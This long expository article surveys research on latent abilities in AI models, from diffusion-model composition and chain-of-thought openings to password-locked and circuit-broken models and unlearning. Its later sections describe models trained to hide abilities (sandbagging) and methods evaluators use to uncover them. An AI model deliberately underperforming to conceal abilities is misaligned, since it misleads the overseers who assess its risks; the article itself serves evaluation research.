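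Separate classifiers estimate the probabilities that a picture has the right shape, colour and size, and the picture's score is the product of the three. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.16, although the average is 0.67. For small blue triangles, the product jumped while an additive score rose smoothly. So far, this could be the same effect that makes the ability to do five-digit sums seem to appear all at once under exact-match scoring.

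The curves for the separate concepts show that the jump also reflects a real improvement in colour. Colour stayed poor until the last stage of training, and this held back performance on the combination. Before then, the triangles were the wrong colour under any scoring rule.

Okawa and colleagues also describe a product that involves no scoring of pictures. Suppose a task needs n separate abilities, and at every training step the model has a chance p of learning each one it lacks. After t steps, the chance that it has all of them is

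P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a model has a 63 per cent chance of having a given ability after 100 steps, but only a 1 per cent chance of having all ten abilities in a set. After 500 steps, the chances are 99 and 94 per cent. The curve for the whole set starts to rise later and climbs more steeply because the model needs every ability in the set.

The formula assumes that the abilities are independent and that a model with all of them can combine them. The second assumption is doubtful. At around the 20th pass, the model could draw blue in some combinations it had not seen, but small blue triangles took about twice as long to learn. If researchers had measured its success with blue, small and triangular things in other pictures and multiplied the results, they would have predicted small blue triangles too early. The product matches the score only when they measure all three on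 the attempted small blue triangles, and then only because they defined the score as that product. The model's record on separate concepts was therefore not enough to derive its success on the combination. The later work on circles suggests this may be because the model was able to make the triangle blue before the prompt could get it to do so.

Sometimes an ability is missing altogether. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose the training pictures so that one value in the prompt occurred only with triangles. The model then drew triangles where it should have drawn circles, and fine-tuning on a missing combination did not fix this. The variety of training examples seems to matter here, since *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of different combinations in the training data affects success on new combinations more than the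 number of pictures does.

### Could the intervention supply the ability?

Changing a network's internal state can produce behaviour that the network would never produce by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one input to another. Suppose one direction in that state differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. Call it disconnected. Another direction could change the output but is the same for both inputs, so it is dormant. Now take a direction halfway between them:

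v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The inputs differ along v because of its disconnected half. Copying the value along v also shifts the state along the dormant half, which changes the output. A researcher might conclude that the network uses v to store the difference, when the experiment has activated an idle pathway.

Methods that search for the most effective direction add to the risk. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example in which a small language model judges a film review. Copying one learned direction of the model's final internal state moved its answer three times as far as copying the whole state, a control that involves no learning. Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training a direction to maximise its effect favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to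 match a target effect, most of the excess disappeared.

Park and colleagues took their directions from the model's own response to colour and size, without training them on pictures of small blue circles. They then chose among 16 settings for the internal intervention (4 bits of information) or five for overprompting (a little over 2 bits), too little to contain instructions for drawing a circle. The extra blue does push the model towards the concept it was getting wrong, but the same push failed before the turn, so it cannot be sufficient by itself. This comparison across training is the best control in the study. Overprompting is also safer evidence than the internal intervention, since it changes only the input and so counts as a background condition in Harding and Sharadin's definition. However, the judging network distinguished blue from red, so a success does not show that the model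 drew the exact shade in the original prompt.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) gave their models much more help in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*. Their pictures show one coloured shape partly behind another. When they removed every picture with a square in front from the training data, prompts could not produce a red triangle behind a green square. Adding a "steering vector" to the processed prompt produced that image more than half the time, but the researchers had fitted the vector to pictures of that same combination. Although the model's weights stayed fixed, the vector could carry information that the model had never received.

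Even with steering, average accuracy fell below 30 per cent when the training captions described fewer than two of the four properties, although the researchers still fitted vectors to the target pictures. The network must therefore contribute something, but the result does not show how much of the square came from the network and how much from the vector.

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses a trained model's noise predictions to find prototypes of concepts, and presents its results as evidence that the model already encodes unseen combinations. But a separate mathematical "teacher" combines the prototypes and guides the image generation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model contained the individual concepts than that it could combine them.

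### Readable information need not be usable

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's internal state. It does not change the network's behaviour, so it cannot give the network an ability, but it can make one seem present. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. By "capability" they mean the outside help that a user's request calls for, not a skill of the model. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does.

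The probes read each model's internal state after the request and before the first word of the answer. On 920 test requests, they got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead asked the same models for the labels, with four solved examples in the prompt, the models got all three right only 54.4 to 69.5 per cent of the time.

The probe results don't establish that the models contain the labels but cannot output them, because each probe learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had four examples and a written explanation of some rather particular rules. Under those rules, for instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests scored 83 to 86 per cent after the same training, so the wording was often enough to predict the label. On requests with misleading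 wording, the probes fell to between 58 and 62 per cent, but the text-only classifiers scored below 39, so the models' internal states do seem to contain something beyond the surface cues those classifiers used.

The models may not use that information. The disconnected direction described by Makelov and colleagues differs between inputs, so a probe could read it perfectly, yet nothing later in the network responds to it. A probe also supplies its own rule for turning thousands of internal numbers into a label, and the network may have no such rule. Choo and colleagues say that to show that a model uses the information, researchers would have to alter these internal states and see whether the model's handling of tools changes. Park and colleagues ran a test of that kind when they strengthened blue and looked at what the model drew.

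## Reasoning that appears after a phrase or two opening words

Strengthening the blue in a prompt could make an image generator draw a circle it had failed to draw. Similarly, researchers have found that a short phrase, or even the first two tokens of a reply, can make a language model that is poor at solving math problems fairly good at it.

### Worked examples, then a single sentence

The first methods gave the model a lot of help. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues used fine-tuning and examples in the prompt to have models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", mainly for tasks about computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used only examples in the prompt, and wrote out the steps between each question and its answer. In one example, Roger has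 five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the written steps are that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

With eight examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly.

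Wei and colleagues also tested two explanations of the improvement. They had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, to test whether it only needed more tokens before its answer. They also had it write the steps after the answer, to test whether the worked examples only activated relevant knowledge. Scores stayed close to the ordinary few-shot level both times, so the improvement depended on the model writing steps with content before its answer.

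Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". They tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. When given eight solved examples without steps, it had scored only 33.8 and 15.6 per cent. The same sentence raised the GSM8K score of the largest PaLM, a base model, from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent, though PaLM scored higher with worked examples, at 56.9 per cent.

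The sentence made little difference on one-step arithmetic problems and did not help on common-sense questions. Such comparisons can mislead, because a low score may reflect the form of a model's answers. This mostly explains an apparent exception on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent with the sentence. When Kojima and colleagues requested the final answer in different words, the model scored 54.3 per cent without any steps. The same change barely affected the gap on MultiArith.

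The five words are the same for every problem, so they can't contain the method for solving any of them. But they do suggest a strategy, which a sceptic could count as help.

### Following a less likely first word

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models only the question, between the labels "Q:" and "A:", and changed how the software picks tokens. Such tests usually use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token every time. Wang and Zhou instead took each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn and decoded greedily from there.

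In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60 per cent of that, and Kylar wants to buy 16. When PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, chose the most likely token at each step, it answered $60. When it started with the tenth most likely first token instead, its reply began "We can calculate the price", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten replies without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer. For an answer of n tokens, this is the average gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each position:

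Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p_first − p_second)

The gap was 0.029 for the greedy answer of $60 and 0.994 for the answer of $64. For 88 of 100 sampled GSM8K problems, the most confident reply contained written steps. The method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent, close to the 67.8 per cent of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 9.9 to 25.1 per cent.

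Choosing one of ten replies adds at most 3.3 bits of information per problem, and here the choice is based on the model's own probabilities. This is good evidence that the models could already reason through many of these problems. But Wang and Zhou found fewer such replies on complicated artificial tasks, where they think worked examples do some "teaching". So worked examples may remind a model of some methods it already knows and teach it others.

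### Two fixed tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for a single opening that would work on every problem. They focused mainly on two base models, Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The software wrote the first two tokens of the reply, and the model continued from there with its weights unchanged. For Olmo, the two tokens were a full stop followed by a blank line (a single token) and then "Okay". For Qwen, they were "Alright" and a comma.

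They compared each model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the opening raised Qwen from 72 to 87 per cent, the same as its reinforcement-learned version. These are the results for Olmo, in per cent:

| Test | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
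|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

The opening matched or beat reinforcement learning on the first three tests but not on the AIME problems. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

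In one MATH-500 problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. When the reply opened with "Answer", Olmo gave 1,002 and stopped after five tokens. When it opened with "Okay", Olmo used 335 tokens and got the correct answer, 1,251.

### Finding the opening without an answer key

If Wang and colleagues had picked the opening that scored best on the test, the correct answers would have influenced their choice. They avoided this by using 30 training problems and ignoring the answers:

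1. They searched for openings of one or two tokens that the model was already likely to produce, and kept 20.
2. For each opening, they sampled 16 replies to each problem and recorded the final answers.
3. They chose the opening whose answers agreed most.

They measured agreement by entropy. If p(a) is the share of replies that give answer a, then

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 replies agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if they are all different. Olmo averaged 1.46 bits without a fixed opening and 0.44 with the chosen one. The replies could also agree on a wrong answer, so the researchers checked the method by scoring 500 openings on MATH-500. The chosen opening ranked eighth, 1.1 percentage points below the best.

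Choosing one of 20 openings takes 4.3 bits, and the same choice served for every problem and every test.

### The chance of an opening and the chance of what follows

A model can fail because it rarely begins well, or because it continues badly however it begins. Wang and colleagues separate the two with a standard rule of probability. For a problem x, an opening c and a continuation y,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

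Fixing the opening sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second alone. To see how much the first factor matters, one can sort Olmo's ordinary replies to MATH-500 by how they began:

| What the model wrote first | Share of 2,000 replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The weighted average is Olmo's score in this sample, 41.5 per cent. After the blank line, 95 per cent of replies continued with "Okay". To check whether easy problems simply attract that opening, the researchers compared replies to the same problem. On 340 problems with both kinds of reply, those that began with a blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often.

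Reinforcement learning mostly changed the first factor. It raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models differed most over the first two tokens and largely agreed after that. Wang and colleagues then had one version of Olmo start each reply and the other finish it:

| Who wrote the opening | Who continued | Correct on MATH-500 |
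|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Reinforcement-learned model | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement-learned model | Reinforcement-learned model | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement-learned model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this test, nearly all the benefit of the training came from the opening words. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities in other conditions is a separate dispute.

The researchers also edited one weight matrix in the base model to make the opening about 95 per cent likely. They computed the edit from ten training problems and some ordinary text, without using any solutions. The edited model did about as well as the original model did when given the opening. The edit changed the weights, but it affected how the model began a reply and taught it nothing about mathematics.

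### Are the replies just longer?

Olmo's average reply grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the fixed opening, so extra length might explain the improvement, but several comparisons count against this. Some other openings led to replies about twice as long as "Okay" did, but those replies scored below the model's ordinary level. When Wang and colleagues cut off all replies at the same length, those that began with "Okay" scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Opening with a blank line and the word "To" raised accuracy to 56.7 per cent, although the typical reply was half its usual length.

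What the model writes in the extra space also matters. After the opening "Problem", it typically produced several hundred tokens but got 6.3 per cent right. In one example, it restated the question and listed the steps to take without carrying them out.

Explicit instructions worked less well than short openings such as "Okay". The researchers searched for openings with an automatic method that used correct answers and improvements proposed by another language model. For Olmo, it found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0 per cent. For Qwen, it found a 64-token paragraph about structuring and checking each step, which scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 86.6 for "Alright" followed by a comma. They ran the method only once per model, but the result makes it unlikely that the short openings work because of the advice they contain.

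### "Chicken" and "duck duck goose"

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to Olmo's mid-training, a stage in which developers continue training a base model on a more selective mixture of text. Olmo's mixture includes reasoning traces, which are long solutions that other language models wrote. About 83 per cent of these traces open with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the effect, they changed the data and repeated part of the training.

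The researchers used a training mixture of 10 billion tokens and replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. After training on the original mixture, replies that began with "Chicken" scored 2.4 per cent on MATH-500. The model tended to write about McNuggets, and when asked to factor an expression, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead. After training on the edited mixture, replies with the same opening scored 37.2 per cent, and the typical continuation was "Chicken, let's see". In ordinary sentences, the word still referred to a bird or a food. When the researchers repeated the edit on the full 100 billion tokens, replies that began with "Chicken" scored 76.9 per cent.

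"Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mixture, scoring 38.3 per cent. Olmo had probably learned the association in earlier training, since the opening helped even before mid-training began. To break the association, the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in many short question-and-answer texts. The model then treated "Okay" as the start of a new question, and the score with that opening fell to 0.2 per cent, while "Chicken" scored 40.1 per cent.

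A similar edit worked on an instruction in the prompt. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the training mixture. The score with "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6.4 to 16.5 per cent, and the score with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2 to 14.9. These scores are low because the training was short. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the phrase, since "Think step by step" improved despite the removal of "step by step" from the data. But "Think duck duck goose" improved nearly four times as much, even though it doesn't describe a way to solve a problem.

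How well "Let's think step by step" works may therefore depend partly on the kind of text that followed such phrases in training. In the "Chicken" experiments, the opening was the same two tokens before and after the edit, so the difference came from the weights.

### The case for a latent ability

The ability looks latent by the first two of the three questions. The base model's weights stayed the same between the failure and the success, and the opening supplied only a few bits of information, unrelated to any particular problem. The model also used this opening unprompted in more than a quarter of its replies. Olmo solved 94.0 per cent of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without help, and 95.4 per cent with the fixed opening, so the opening mainly made it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. On AIME 2024, however, Qwen's figure rose from 37.9 to 61.5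 per cent, so the opening led to solutions that 16 ordinary attempts usually missed.

The same tokens do little for a model that lacks the right training. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta base model about the size of Olmo, scored 0.5 per cent on MATH-500 without an opening and 2.0 per cent with Olmo's. Most of its replies contained no answer the software could find. When Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7 per cent, and every opening they tried lowered that score. They suggest that Llama may have been trained on different reasoning data. If so, Olmo has an ability it is not using, like Aristotle's man who has learned grammar but is thinking of something else, while Llama has had less of the relevant training.

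### What a transformer can't do in one pass

The opposing argument starts from the network's design. Olmo-3-7B computes each new token by passing numbers through its 32 layers once, in order, however long the problem is. Wider layers let it do more at each step but don't add steps.

Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they grow. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person can keep track by updating the order after each swap. A network that has to name the final order immediately must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no such network could do this for lists of every length.

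*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the formal results, nearly all of which limit transformers without a chain of thought to a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only as a power of the input's length. Each gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. The cup problem is thought to lie outside this class.

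Written steps overcome the limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. The next pass can then start from what the last layer computed. With the cups, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. Olmo's five-token answer about the music students allowed at most 5 × 32 = 160 layers in sequence, while the 335-token answer allowed up to 10,720.

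How much a transformer gains depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n:

- **About log n steps.** *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that this adds little. On the usual assumptions of complexity theory, a transformer still can't determine in general whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets.
- **A number of steps that grows as a power of n.** *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers can then solve every problem that circuits of similarly limited size can solve. This class, P/poly, includes everything an ordinary computer can work out in a number of steps that grows as a power of n.
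- **Unlimited steps.** A transformer can then carry out any computer program.

The proofs typically show how a transformer could imitate a simple computer by writing tokens that record the machine's state and memory contents. In experiments, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* found that transformers without written steps either needed very many layers to solve such problems or failed altogether.

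If a problem needs more serial computation than one pass provides, no prompt can reveal an ability to solve it in one pass. On this view, the system that solves it is the model together with the text it writes. The experiment with dots fits this view, because dots make the reply longer but don't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

### How far the theorems reach

These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show that a hundred-word MATH-500 problem is too hard for one pass through Olmo's 32 layers. Many of the easier problems probably aren't. The theorems also show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training may not have produced such weights. Llama, for example, can write as many tokens as Olmo but benefits far less from them.

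A correct answer after written steps does not prove that the model used the steps. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out that the question is still in the input when the model writes its answer, so the model can answer from the question directly. The paper cites earlier studies in which models justified answers they had reached on other grounds, or gave the right result after a mistake in the steps. In such cases, the written steps are a poor guide to the computation and may not have been part of it.

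Models can also get more serial computation without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Under certain formal assumptions, they can do everything that a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. So a single pass lacks repetition, and writing is one way to provide it.

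### The model and its notes

The two sides may be describing different systems. Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers on paper but not in her head has the ability to multiply them, and people credit her with it because the paper was blank when she started. They would hesitate if the partial products were already written on it. In Olmo's case, the text already supplied was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay".

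Olmo could already read its own output when it answered "1002", because the software was feeding each token back into the network, just as it did during the longer reply. The fixed opening changed what the model wrote. The ability was therefore latent in the model running in this loop. A single pass through the network lacked the ability, both before and after the opening was added, wherever the problem needs more steps than the layers allow.

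Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a similar result, since the background conditions it allows may include a blank sheet.

On the third question, a long reply is derivable in the same way as Bedau's patterns of cells, because anyone with the weights could work it out by computing one pass after another. The formal results also explain why many small steps can accomplish what one pass can't. But they apply to any transformer, so nobody could have deduced from them that Olmo would start taking those steps after "Okay" and not after "Answer". Wang and colleagues had to run a search and then turn to the training data to work that out.

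## Models with a known hidden ability, and how little training brings it back

Wang and colleagues had to infer from Olmo's replies that it could already solve problems it was getting wrong. Other researchers avoid that inference by hiding an ability in a model themselves. They train the model to answer well only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, then try to get the good answers back without the trigger. Trying to make a model show an ability it may have is called elicitation. Because the researchers have measured how well the model does with the trigger, they know how much ability there is to recover, and can attribute a poor result to the elicitation method rather than to a missing ability.

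### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a password as the trigger. To hide a model's programming ability, they fine-tuned it on a strong model's answers to prompts that contained the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The locked model was a 7-billion-weight programming model from DeepSeek, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights. They also locked models on competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU.

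The password contains no information about programming, and the weights are the same whether or not the prompt includes it. So the locked model has the ability by any of the standards discussed so far. Greenblatt and colleagues' standard sets a limit that Harding and Sharadin's definition lacks. Under it, a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not effectively supply the ability. For translating French words, the prompt may include an instruction to imitate a professional translator, but not a French–English dictionary. Many prompts fall between those two, and the definition doesn't settle which of them are reasonable.

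### How many demonstrations it takes

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password, and tested them on new problems. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a whole program contains more information than the letter of an option and is harder to memorise.

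A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the training must mostly have weakened the rule that made good answers depend on the password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker Meta model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

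In one check, the demonstrations came from the same weak model that the locked model was already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The demonstrations were no better than the answers the locked model was already giving, so it can't have learned the improvement from them. Further training of almost any kind may weaken a lock like this a little.

### Training on one subject, recovering another

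Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both mathematics and programming, then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one of the two tasks. Averaged over both tasks, the model usually recovered as much performance as when the demonstrations covered both. Recovery on a task missing from the demonstrations is harder to explain as new learning than recovery on the task they covered. Training on one branch or one difficulty level of mathematics also completely restored performance on the others. On MMLU, the result depended on which group of subjects they used for training.

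Recovery spread in this way even when each subject had its own password. But those locks were weaker to begin with. Models with separate passwords did better without the password, and worse with it, than models with a single password.

Training on demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did not work well. The lock had spread to that subject too, and training there removed it no more efficiently.

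### When there are rewards but no demonstrations

An evaluator may be able to recognise a correct answer but not produce one. This will become more common if models acquire abilities that no human demonstrator has. In such cases the evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers.

In one version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the locked model attempts 640 problems and the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 best answers. They repeat this 50 times. They score each answer only as right or wrong, and break ties at random. If the model solves 20 per cent of the problems, it produces about 128 correct answers, so all 64 training examples are correct. If it solves 1 per cent, it produces about six, and the other 58 examples are wrong answers picked at random.

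Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in criticising programs, where the models' imitation of a weak model was right often enough to earn rewards. It did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, is very bad. It failed completely when the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens. All these models had the ability, but a developer who relied on rewards alone could easily have concluded that some of them lacked it.

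### Fine-tuning compared with prompts and with removing heads

Fine-tuning looks less effective in later experiments. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two kinds of locked model introduced in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025). One kind is password-locked and gives wrong answers without the password. The other has an additional stage of training, called circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal state as well as its answers when the password is absent, to make the ability harder to recover.

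Niyigaba and colleagues made both kinds from models by the French company Mistral, in a base version and a version that follows instructions. The table gives the accuracy after each attempt, in per cent:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-following | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
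| Reply opens with a phrase promising the correct answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise added to all weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, plain prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. These models were locked differently from those of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this one. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained their MMLU model to keep giving weak answers even when the prompt included a correctly solved example. They also say that any such result depends on both the quality of the lock and the method used to unlock the model.

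The third column shows that using only one method can underestimate a model's ability. The same circuit-broken base model scored 27 per cent when given five solved examples and 61 per cent when given a single opening phrase.

The last row is the researchers' own method. They compared the model's attention heads when it was underperforming and when it was answering better, and looked for heads that stopped varying together with the rest of their group. For the locked models, they used replies that began with the promising phrase as the better condition, and did not use the password. They then either switched off the selected heads or trained a small adjustment to them.

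They tested switching heads off on models with no lock, which they had told to answer wrongly. Under that instruction, a Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 24 per cent on MMLU. Switching off the selected heads raised this to 53 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22. Fine-tuning on only four correct answers raised the score to 68 per cent, and the trained adjustment raised it to 71. Across the models they tested, switching off the selected heads lowered scores under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

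The main advantage over fine-tuning is consistency. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations gave very different results from run to run. With sixteen, it became stable and scored 73.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 71.5 for the trained adjustment. Switching heads off also helped little with a mathematics model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, which reached only 10.9 per cent.

### How many weights have to change

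In all these experiments, someone had deliberately hidden the ability. When researchers fine-tune an ordinary model and its score rises, they have to decide whether they revealed an ability or taught one. One approach is to restrict the training so severely that the model could not learn much from it.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by choosing a number of weights at random and training only those. The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that this limited training achieves. If s₀ is the score before any fine-tuning, s_full the score after fine-tuning the whole model, and s_k the score after training k weights, then

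share recovered = (s_k − s₀) / (s_full − s₀)

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50 per cent of the gap between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. If fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40 to 80, training a hundred weights would raise it to as much as 60, and training about ten thousand would raise it to 78. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap recovered, and the pattern held across several kinds of task and families of model. The paper treats these counts as upper bounds, since choosing the weights better might reduce the number needed.

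A weight stored in the usual 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, far too few for the table of two-digit sums, which takes about 60,000. Ten thousand weights can hold up to 160,000 bits, more than enough for the whole table. Training probably uses only a fraction of that capacity. Even so, the result for 100 weights is much better evidence of a latent ability than the result for 10,000, although training 10,000 recovers more.

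The share recovered can also overstate how much ability was hidden, because full fine-tuning may teach the model something new. The gap between s₀ and s_full can therefore include both ability that training revealed and ability that it taught, and the share recovered doesn't separate the two.

### Counting bits instead of weights

A later measure counts the information that training puts into the weights, however many weights there are. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that a model's loss on an answer is also the number of bits needed to send that answer, if sender and receiver both have the model and use its predictions as a code. The lower the probability the model gives an answer, the more bits it takes to send.

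Suppose Alice sends Bob the answers to n training questions, one at a time. They start with identical copies of the model and train both copies on each answer as soon as Bob has it. If θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before question i, the total cost is

MDL = Σ loss(θᵢ₋₁; question i, answer i)

Part of that cost remains even for the finished model, because it is still not certain of every answer. Subtracting that part, measured on new questions, leaves the excess description length:

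EDL = MDL − n × (average loss of the finished model on new questions)

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits. Model A reaches 0.1 bits after five questions, while Model B improves steadily over all 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending all 1,000 answers | 109.5 bits | about 1,050 bits |
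| Cost with the finished model | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Excess description length | 9.5 bits | about 950 bits |

Model A and Model B scored the same as each other both before and after training, but Model B had to learn a hundred times as much information. Model A probably already had most of what it needed.

EDL excludes pure memorising. If the training answers are random, the trained model does no better on new questions, and the EDL stays near zero. But learning the form of an answer, such as replying with a letter, adds to the EDL. Donoway and colleagues say this effect appears briefly, early in training. A small EDL could therefore come largely from the model learning the answer format.

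*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance than when the model had to learn it. Often a few bits from one example unlocked much of the model's best performance. The paper also reports controlled experiments in which the difference depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. Without those experiments the argument would be circular, because needing few bits would be both the definition of already having an ability and the evidence for it.

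A low count can still mislead, because the missing piece of an ability may be very small. Take a code that shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places in the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, so a model that understands such codes and lacks only the key needs about 4.6 bits of information to read every message, and one decoded word can supply them. It is accurate to say either that training revealed an ability to decode or that it taught the model this code. If the code instead replaces each letter with an arbitrary other one, the key takes about 88 bits. No particular number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching it.

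### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Researchers can distinguish hidden from absent more clearly when they study knowledge of facts. Developers sometimes try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and it is often unclear whether they have removed the knowledge or only hidden it. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these may suppress a model's outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. Other methods change the weights, and it is less obvious whether those remove the knowledge.

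Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has removed this fact, the weights afterwards should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer, Y, share no information:

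I(U(θ), Y) = 0

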